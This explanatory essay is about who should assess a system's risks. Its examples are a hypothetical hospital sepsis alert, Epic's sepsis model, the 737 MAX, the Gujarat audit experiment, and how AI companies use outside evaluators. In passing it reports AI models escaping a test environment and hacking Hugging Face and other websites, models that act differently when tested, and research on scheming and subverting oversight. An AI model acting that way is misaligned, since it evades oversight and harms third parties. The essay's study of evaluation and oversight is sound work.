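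Owners also have to predict how their projects will go. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimate how long they will take to finish their own tasks, but not how long others will take. In one study, 37 psychology students expected to finish their theses in 33.9 days on average and needed 55.5. Even their average estimate for the worst case, 48.6 days, was too short. When predicting, people imagined how the plan would unfold and explained away their past delays. The optimism disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their predictions with relevant past experience. If the hospital's board asks how quickly a faulty alert could be back in service, the owner is likely to describe his plan, while a colleague may ask how long the last repair took.

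### Shared assumptions: the Epic sepsis model

Even an owner with nothing to gain could miss a risk by testing the system with the same assumptions he used to build it. A well-known example in medicine is a sepsis alert from Epic Systems, whose software keeps the patient records of many US hospitals. Epic trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. The model updated each patient's sepsis score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In its documentation, Epic reported an area under the curve of between 0.76 and 0.83. This is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

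In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, which used it. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, and measured an area under the curve of 0.63. At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, catching 843 cases of sepsis and missing 1,709 (67 per cent). About one alert in eight was correct, the same proportion as at the invented hospital, though that hospital's alert misses far fewer cases. Doctors had failed to give antibiotics in time in only 183 of the cases that the model caught.

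Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how success is defined. The Michigan team counted only the scores the model produced before the onset of sepsis. When they included scores from the three hours after onset, the result rose to about 0.80. Epic's model also used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could go up because a doctor already suspected an infection. The published accuracy could look good without anyone cheating, because developers who use the same definition of success in training and testing tend to get a good result, even if the definition suits patients badly.

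Epic objected that the Michigan team had not tuned the alert to its own hospital. A lower threshold would have caught more cases and raised more false alarms, but it could not have improved the area under the curve, which takes every threshold into account. In October 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

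Later studies differ on how useful the original model was. Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, found in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that it did about as well as chance when they excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act on their own suspicions. But in a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner when staff could see the alert. A model that ranks patients poorly may still prompt a busy department to act. Epic's own figure could not have shown either result. The Michigan researchers could get their result because they had the patient files, which Epic did not, and this weakens the argument that the builder knows most.

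### Delivery pressure: the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it delegates much of the work. Since 2009, Boeing has had an Organization Designation Authorization, under which it selects and pays employees who approve parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf. The arguments for letting Boeing do this, as for any owner, are that its engineers understand the aircraft and that a government review of every detail would take years.

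Boeing hurried to develop the 737 MAX because its rival Airbus was already selling a new fuel-efficient aircraft. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, and Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the tail's stabiliser at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a false sensor reading set off the software on Lion Air Flight 610, and all 189 people on board died. The same thing happened on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on March 10, 2019, and 157 people died.

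In its final report of September 2020, the US House transportation committee blamed production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest among the delegated employees, and weak oversight by the FAA. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and had called the outcome catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

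Other inquiries disagreed about how much to blame delegation. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about the software to judge it, and found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff. A committee appointed by the US transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was generally sound but needed improvements. Later that year, Congress largely sided with the critics and gave the FAA a say in which company employees could represent it.

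By Boeing's own account, some of the concealment was deliberate. In a January 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022. Tougher penalties might have deterred the deception, but they would not have corrected the four-second assumption, which many of the engineers seem to have believed. Someone without a delivery date to meet needed to see the simulator result and have the power to act on it. The FAA had that power but, according to the House committee, never saw the result.

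### How AI companies divide the roles

The leading AI companies mostly assess their own models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members' internal teams usually start by testing whether a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the Forum's view, outside assessments can complement this work but do not replace it.

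Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, internal experts assess the risks and draft a risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release. Afterwards they share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the company's directors. The board and the Trust must approve a report only if marginal risk plays a major role in it, meaning the company argues that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

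The officer's post has existed since the first version of the policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes. The officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models, oversees the policy's implementation, interprets it in doubtful cases and proposes changes to it. In November 2026 the officer was Sam McCandlish, who also leads much of Anthropic's safety work, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). So when he approves a risk report, he is partly judging safeguards he is responsible for. He has knowledge of the subject and the authority to stop a release, which an outsider might lack. But he is also a co-founder of Anthropic, which was planning to sell shares to the public that same month.

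Anthropic has some checks on the two decision-makers. At least 200 employees receive the full report and can object to it. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy to someone other than the officer, and a complaint about the officer himself can go to a board member. Since April 29, 2026, the Trust has been able to order an external review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, and thezvi advised it to do so next time. Unless the Trust orders one, an external review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached that degree.

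Anthropic also writes the thresholds it measures its models against, and it revised one in May 2026 and another in July. It said the first change better matched the threat it had in mind and the second responded to problems that had come up in discussion. Definitions do need repair, as the sepsis figures show. But thezvi expects AI companies to change or otherwise get around a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and he would like them to honour such limits even when that seems pointless. He also objects to the August report's assumption that monitoring would reveal a badly misbehaving model. He points out that in 141,006 instances during an evaluation, a model had unintended internet access, and that in three incidents it hacked real websites. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

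The same commentary credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming facts that it could have kept quiet, so a self-assessment can be candid about facts, but its conclusions may still be unsound. thezvi complains that the report concedes versions of his objections in several places without changing its conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that reviewed the company's internal data, thought the public version understated how fast development was accelerating.

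OpenAI put a committee between the people who test a model and the people who release it. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can accept or reject their advice, and a board committee oversees the process. This separates the advice from the decision more clearly than Anthropic's arrangement does. But in both companies, executives who want to release the product decide whether it is safe enough. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

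### Dividing facts from ratings in the hospital

As a compromise, the owner could supply the facts and someone else could rate the risk. NTIA recommends something similar, asking auditors to check that an organisation has an internal reviewer who has enough authority and was not directly involved in developing or operating the system. The hypothetical hospital could ask its medical director, who did not choose the alert, to rate the risk. Whether this would work depends on which of the board's five questions she has to answer.

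The owner's analyst can count the cases that the alert missed last month, but the medical director should define a miss before anyone sees the month's results. She should also state that weekends count. Counting late flags as misses raises the miss rate from 22.5 to 37.5 per cent, and the former head had promised to switch the alert off if it missed one case in four. Both figures are truthful, but the choice between them would decide whether the alert stayed on, so whoever makes that choice largely determines the rating.

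Whether nurses act on the alerts is also a question of fact, but the owner's message log doesn't show whether they go to the patient's bed after opening one. The ward managers know more about that, but they are responsible for the nurses' response and may want it to look good. The medical director would need to hear from the nurses and read a sample of patient files. If the hospital relies on the owner for all the facts, the director will base her rating on the log instead of on what the nurses do.

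If the board asks whether anyone would notice an overnight failure, the owner will probably describe what is supposed to happen. The students made the same mistake about their theses, and a second person who rates the owner's description will repeat it. If the hospital switches the alert off for a night to find out, the medical director should choose the date and keep it from the owner, who could otherwise remind the night staff to watch the screen.

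The compromise is most useful for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The owner knows that the alert missed 9 patients and raised 219 false alarms at its current threshold. If he reports only those figures, the medical director can only accept or reject the balance he chose. If he also reports that a lower threshold would have missed 5 patients and raised 400 false alarms, she can ask whether catching four more patients is worth 181 extra false alarms, or about 45 per patient. She could also have him list the weaknesses in his own case before she reads the rest, the exercise that worked for Babcock and colleagues.

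The rater may have her own bias toward refusing too often. People will blame her if she approves the alert and it fails, but they are unlikely to blame her if she refuses it and a patient dies whom it would have saved. She should therefore have to justify a refusal as fully as an approval, with an estimate of what happens to patients without the alert.

Answering "Who will switch the alert off if it goes wrong, and on what sign?" means choosing a sign and promising to act on it, rather than giving facts and a rating. The medical director can choose the sign, but the owner or the IT manager on call has to make the promise. The owner might find reasons to wait for another month's figures, because he would be stopping his own project. The hospital could let either the owner or the medical director order the shutdown, and require the IT manager to obey whichever of them calls first.

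## What makes a reviewer independent

The hospital's medical director did not choose the sepsis alert, so she has less reason than its owner to defend it. But she and the owner work for the same chief executive, who may be fond of the alert, and the owner's analyst prepares the figures she reads. She is independent in one respect and dependent in others. A board that wants to know how far to trust a reviewer has to look at five things separately:

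- Reporting line: who can give the reviewer orders, and who receives the findings.
- Money: who pays, and whether the payment could depend on the answer.
- Career: who can promote or dismiss the reviewer, or offer the next job.
- Prior involvement: whether the reviewer helped to choose, build or improve the thing under review.
- Control over the questions: who decides what the reviewer examines, asks and publishes.

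The hospital's head of internal audit reports to the board but draws her salary from the hospital. A consultant hired by the owner for two weeks has no boss there, though she may hope for a second contract. A retired engineer from the software company might check the alert without pay, but he would be checking his own code. A good reporting line does not make up for financial dependence or for reviewing one's own work. For example, the Boeing employees who approved parts of the 737 MAX represented the FAA but depended on Boeing for their pay.

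Control over the questions is easy to overlook, because a reviewer with no ties to anyone can still be given a harmless question. If the hospital asks a professor whether the alert sends its messages on time, she may do careful, honest work without anyone learning how many cases the alert missed. AI companies now face this criticism. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which employees they speak to.

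The assessors do have some freedom. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. But a team that chooses its methods may not choose what to apply them to. According to Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will set its own priorities, but within a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its type.

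### Independence in fact and in appearance

The accounting profession's international code of ethics requires auditors to be independent in two ways. Independence of mind, also called independence in fact, means nothing improper influences the auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance means a reasonable and informed outsider would have no reason to suspect such influence.

A recent AI investigation shows how independence in fact can differ from independence in appearance. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. OpenAI invited outside researchers, including two from METR, to investigate. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit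 foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That is relevant to independence in fact, but an outsider who learns of the marriage still has to trust that the investigator was impartial.

Visible ties are often better evidence of whether a reviewer is impartial than the reviewer's sincere assurance, because reviewers are poor judges of their own impartiality. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, for instance, advisers barely noticed how much their role had skewed their estimates.

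Strict rules about appearances would also exclude many people who can do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the companies. The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

How independent a reviewer looks also depends on what it discloses. METR discloses its ties, so it can look less independent than an evaluator that has similar ties but doesn't disclose them. A common disclosure form would reduce this disadvantage, and several evaluators have voluntarily adopted one, AEF-1, which includes questions about conflicts of interest.

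### Five threats from the accounting code

The same code lists five threats to an auditor's independence. It expects auditors to identify them, judge how serious they are, and then remove them, reduce them or turn down the work. All five now occur in AI evaluation.

A reviewer has a self-interest threat when they stand to gain or lose by the result. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of assessors who hold shares in an AI company. Many people with the right skills come from these companies, and they usually cannot sell their shares for some time after leaving. An assessor who holds such shares could lose money by publishing an alarming report.

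A self-review threat arises when people judge their own earlier work. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, studies what happens inside AI models. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. If Goodfire helps fix a fault and later reports on how well the training went, it is partly judging its own work. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

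Apollo Research has a milder version of the problem. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work in which Apollo tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Six Apollo staff will now spend four months examining, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert oversight. Testing a method compromises a reviewer less than designing it, but Apollo would find it awkward to discover a flaw that its earlier tests missed.

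An advocacy threat exists when the reviewer also promotes the client's position or product. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators. NPR found that Accenture already had a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and that neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press releases. Even if different people do the two jobs, a report that Anthropic's models were unsafe could make them harder for Accenture to promote.

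Familiarity makes reviewers too sympathetic. METR works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and it disclosed that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. It says it now has a policy of weighing a person's skills against possible bias.

The fifth threat is intimidation, in which pressure deters the reviewer from speaking freely. The pressure can be unspoken. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to her that they choose their words carefully "because we want them to let us back in". The station's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* doesn't identify the evaluators, so readers can't tell how many feel this way or what they have left unsaid.

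People who talk to reviewers can also feel pressure. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

### Ranking the usual reviewers

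*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, distinguishes three degrees of independence. Independence is low when people with privileged access assess their own organisation, medium when a credible and reasonably disinterested party verifies an organisation's systems or practices, and high when impartial reviewers probe an organisation's claims with no limits on what they may ask or how they describe their findings. Bogen judges independence by who chooses the systems, sets the questions and controls the disclosure of results. By that standard, the four assessors at OpenAI fall short of high independence, regardless of their finances.

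The table applies these three degrees to each of the five parts. The ratings are rough judgements about typical cases, and they measure independence from the managers of the organisation that owns the system.

| Reviewer | Reporting line | Money | Career | Prior involvement | Control over questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague of the owner | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Risk function | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
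| Internal audit | High | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Paid outside firm | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Donor-funded evaluator | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Regulator | High | High | Medium | High | High |

Internal audit is more independent than an outside firm in several respects. A firm hired by the owner reports to the owner and answers the questions in its contract, whereas internal audit reports to the board. If the board hires the firm instead, the firm also reports to the board, but the hospital still pays it. Internal audit loses its advantage when the hospital as a whole is in question, since a patient's family would not regard the hospital's own auditors as outsiders.

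Regulators are the most independent reviewers, but their independence can be compromised too. Their staff may want jobs in the industry later, and a regulator that has approved a product has a stake in that approval, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. Reviewers also need more than independence. Bogen points out that people with direct access can produce thorough assessments, and that a review with little independence can still lead to useful changes. The analyst who knows about the Sunday laboratory service may find a fault that no regulator would.

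### What happened when someone else paid the auditors

The good causal evidence on reviewer independence is about money, and it comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, for which an auditor visits three times to measure emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

The scheme's rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed an auditor who filed false reports to be stripped of its certificate. But many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when an honest one would have cost up to about 40,000 at a typical textile plant.

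In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random for a new system and left the others under the old rules. The new system had four elements:

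- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

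Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Suspiciously, 73 per cent of the auditors' figures fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' figures. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

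The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, or 23 percentage points, but the auditors still reported compliance about 5 points more often than the colleges did. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). The plants with the highest readings made most of the reductions.

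Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm reported higher pollution under the new rules than under the old ones, so the difference wasn't simply a result of the new system attracting more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four elements together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, although they have some weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the elements depend on one another. If plants had continued to choose their auditors, for instance, auditors who wanted more work would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, even with backchecks. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

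### How much of this applies to AI

In much of AI evaluation today, as in the old Gujarat scheme, the client picks the reviewer, often pays it and can drop it afterwards. The same Gujarat firms were more truthful under different terms, so changing the terms on which AI evaluators work may achieve more than looking for more honest evaluators. Rotating auditors every three years and threatening to decertify them did not stop the false reports in Gujarat while the plants still chose and paid their auditors.

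But many of the Gujarat auditors were making up readings, and changing how people are paid can get them to take measurements they used to skip. It may have less effect on an evaluator who runs every test but interprets ambiguous results generously. The professional auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment seem to have erred in this way, and AI evaluation produces many ambiguous results.

Backchecks also need something that two people can measure the same way. Smoke particles have a legal limit and a standard measurement procedure. AI evaluators have no agreed limit for how often a model may deceive its users, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to know whether results hold outside the tested settings. A second evaluator could therefore get a different result even if the first was honest and competent. Backchecks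 would suit narrower questions, such as whether a stored version of a model gets the reported score on a fixed test. They would also suit the hospital, where a second person could count the missed cases from patient files.

Random assignment works if reviewers can replace one another. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were available in the first year, all certified for the same job. An AI evaluator that specialises in biology can't replace one that specialises in hacking. The plants also had to submit to an audit, whereas AI companies still mostly decide whether to let evaluators in.

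Plant owners also had reason to fear an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Without that threat, making audits more truthful might not have reduced pollution.

### Who pays AI evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the best-known nonprofit in the field. It says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, and it did not charge OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. But the companies let it use their models without charging it for all the computing power. METR acknowledges that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

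Other reviewers are paid by the companies they review. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators and justified this by saying the work was important and urgent. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that it had paid private consultants for some outside evaluations and that payment did not depend on what they found. Under those terms, a critical consultant still gets paid but might not be hired again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described this worry to CNBC as an auditor asking, "Is my business going to dry up?"

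Investors also back some evaluators. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models perform in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 that year. Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI of more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. He takes the refusal as a sign of the firm's motives, and it does reflect well on them. But a firm has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with a client that might one day buy it.

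The evaluators are tiny compared with the companies. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over the preceding six months, but it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff. The leading AI companies have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. Some people on each side may want to work for the other, and an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. Such moves bring evaluators knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, but an evaluator who hopes to join a company may be reluctant to offend a future employer. OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

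Relying on donations can create a different bias. Some critics distrust evaluators, including people at METR, because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of its members consider advanced AI very dangerous, and if an evaluator's donors share that view, its reports could overstate the danger. The "high" rating for money in the table above refers only to independence from the company.

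### Pooled and public funding

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025 they estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large US companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and consult industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

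Anthropic also thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, supports pooling because bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted before the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two rating agencies, one that charged bond sellers and one that charged investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the agency that charged sellers plausibly had more business at stake.

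A fund would be similar to the central pool in Gujarat, but its independence would depend on who controls it. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies, to convene the founding members and provide the first money. If the contributions are voluntary, a company could also threaten to stop paying when it dislikes an assessor. A levy required by law would be safer, and so would a rule that no contributor can veto an assessor.

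Public funding can also weaken a reviewer's independence, because a government that counts on the AI industry for economic growth may not want bad news about it. OpenAI gave early versions of its o3 model to government institutes in the US and the UK, whose budgets depend on governments rather than AI companies. In September 2026 a White House official told Curi that the top companies should agree among themselves on what they want.

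Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that wants governments to license independent verification organisations. He argues that without licensing, evaluators who depend on the big companies for revenue would have an incentive to "start rubber-stamping stuff". Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT sees a risk in legal requirements themselves. He argues that organisations that undergo an assessment only to comply tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. He may be right about cooperation, but the Gujarat plants were complying with a legal requirement, and they cut their pollution when the audits became reliable.

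None of these funding schemes guarantees that a company will cooperate with its assessor. Duflo and colleagues could pay auditors from a pool and also forbid the plants to dismiss them. An AI fund that could not forbid dismissal would remove the fee as a source of pressure, but the company would still control the assessor's access.

### An evaluator that needs the company's permission

METR is already in roughly this position. If it found that a company's new model was more dangerous than the company claimed, it would lose no fee by publishing. It reports to its own board, and the company cannot dismiss its staff. But much of its most valuable work requires unreleased models, which only the company can provide. If the company refused it access next time, METR's donors might wonder what they are paying for, and its researchers might go somewhere with better access. Access can therefore influence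 an evaluator much as a fee would. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

METR's record is better than this suggests. It disagreed publicly with Anthropic about how fast development was accelerating, and Anthropic was still discussing a form of embedded evaluation with it in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than three months after the Hugging Face report. Turning METR away would have looked bad for OpenAI while it was under political pressure, so a famous evaluator has some bargaining power. A company could stop working with a small, little-known evaluator without any press coverage. METR's record also includes only what it chose to publish, so it can't show whether METR softened a sentence or chose a less sensitive topic.

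Readers can therefore give METR's criticisms considerable weight, because it had reasons not to make them. If METR doesn't mention a problem, that is weaker evidence that none exists, especially if the company decided what METR could look at. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to give several evaluation groups full editorial control and the same access as the companies' own safety staff. If several groups had access, each would know that another might publish what it left out.

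The hospital could face the same problem with a university researcher who has a public grant to study the sepsis alert and needs only patient files from the hospital. If the hospital renews her permission to use them every six months, she will have to think about the next renewal whenever she writes up a result. A three-year agreement that only the board can end early would give the owner of the alert much less power over what she writes.

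## What a reviewer must know and be allowed to see

Outsiders generally have less reason than insiders to give a pleasing answer, but they also know less about the system they are judging. The university researcher with the public grant has little reason to overrate the sepsis alert, but she works only from patient files, which record who developed sepsis and when each patient received antibiotics. She can't learn from them whether the night nurses read the alert's messages, and nobody has told her that the laboratory runs a reduced service on Sundays. The owner's analyst knows about the Sunday service, but he works for the owner.

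The reviewer could learn much of what she doesn't know if the hospital gave her a desk, a login and an introduction to the nurses. But she would then hear the analyst's explanation of an odd figure before she had formed her own, and she would have lunch with the people whose work she might criticise. She would probably sign a confidentiality agreement and learn things she could not publish. The hospital could also take away her login. So a board that lets a reviewer in has to decide who chooses what she sees and what she may say about it afterwards.

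### Four kinds of access

Access to the model means being able to run the system and study its outputs. A reviewer with the weakest access uses the same version as the public. One with stronger access can test unreleased versions, read a model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) or fine-tune it (train it further on her own examples). *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early assessment that the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, could not reliably judge the dangerous capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4 without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought.

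A reviewer who tests a model on the company's computers may reveal her questions to the company, which could then train the model to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a technical remedy. Three Google DeepMind researchers write that in their company's version, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and they expect this guarantee to matter most in cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

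A reviewer with access to documents such as risk reports, test results, policies and minutes can find out what a company knew and whether its evidence supports its conclusion. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, METR objected that a survey Anthropic cited was weak evidence because of its sample size and framing. But people write documents for a purpose, and a policy may describe a check that nobody carries out.

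A reviewer with access to internal systems can search the code, training data, monitoring tools and logs to see whether a safeguard operates as the policy describes and when a worrying behaviour first appeared. Suppose a model lets its operators shut it down in every test. It may have learned to accept shutdown in general or only to pass that kind of test, and its answers would look the same in both cases. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports the view of John Steidley of Palisade Research that only training data and evaluation logs can reveal whether a company trained a model to do well on such a test.

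Access to staff means being able to question the people who do the work, preferably without their managers present. Employees know why a team dropped a test or which alarm everyone ignores. They can also be mistaken or hold things back out of loyalty, so interviews are often most useful for showing a reviewer where to look.

| Access to | In the hospital, a reviewer could | She could settle | She still would not know |
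|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Run the alert on old patient records | How many of those cases it misses | Whether anyone acts on the alerts |
| Documents | Read the contract, risk forms and minutes | Who promised to switch it off, and on what sign | Whether that person could do it tonight |
| Internal systems | Search patient files and the message log | How many cases the alert missed last month | Why a nurse ignored a message |
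| Staff | Interview nurses and the analyst | Whether the person named to stop the alert knows about the job | How often something a nurse describes happens |

Two reviewers with full access could still disagree about whether the remaining risk to patients is acceptable, because they might weigh missed cases against nurses' time differently. But each would find it harder to defend a judgement that ignored the facts.

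### Why a finished model is not enough

Until recently, AI companies mostly showed outsiders a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too little. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before releasing it. Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff run it. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo adds that no test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

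Apollo therefore argues for embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. Apollo was trying to become one, so it stood to benefit from the conclusion. But the first two reasons don't depend on trusting Apollo, because nobody can learn from a model's answers how the company monitors the model.

Access helps a reviewer only if she understands what she sees. An accountant could have every patient file in the hospital and still not recognise a late diagnosis of sepsis. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

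### Four levels of assurance

Reviewers with different access can publish similar-sounding conclusions, and a reader may not notice that one of them mostly took the company's word. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, an auditing organisation launched in January 2026. The paper uses "frontier" for the most capable AI systems, meaning those no more than a year behind the best.

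- AAL-1: auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly vouch for the properties of a particular system. The paper describes this as the peak of practice at the time and recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2: auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. This is the paper's near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.
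- AAL-3: auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted and look at the full range of relevant systems and processes. Nobody can yet do this, for both technical and organisational reasons.
- AAL-4: auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company. This too is not yet feasible.

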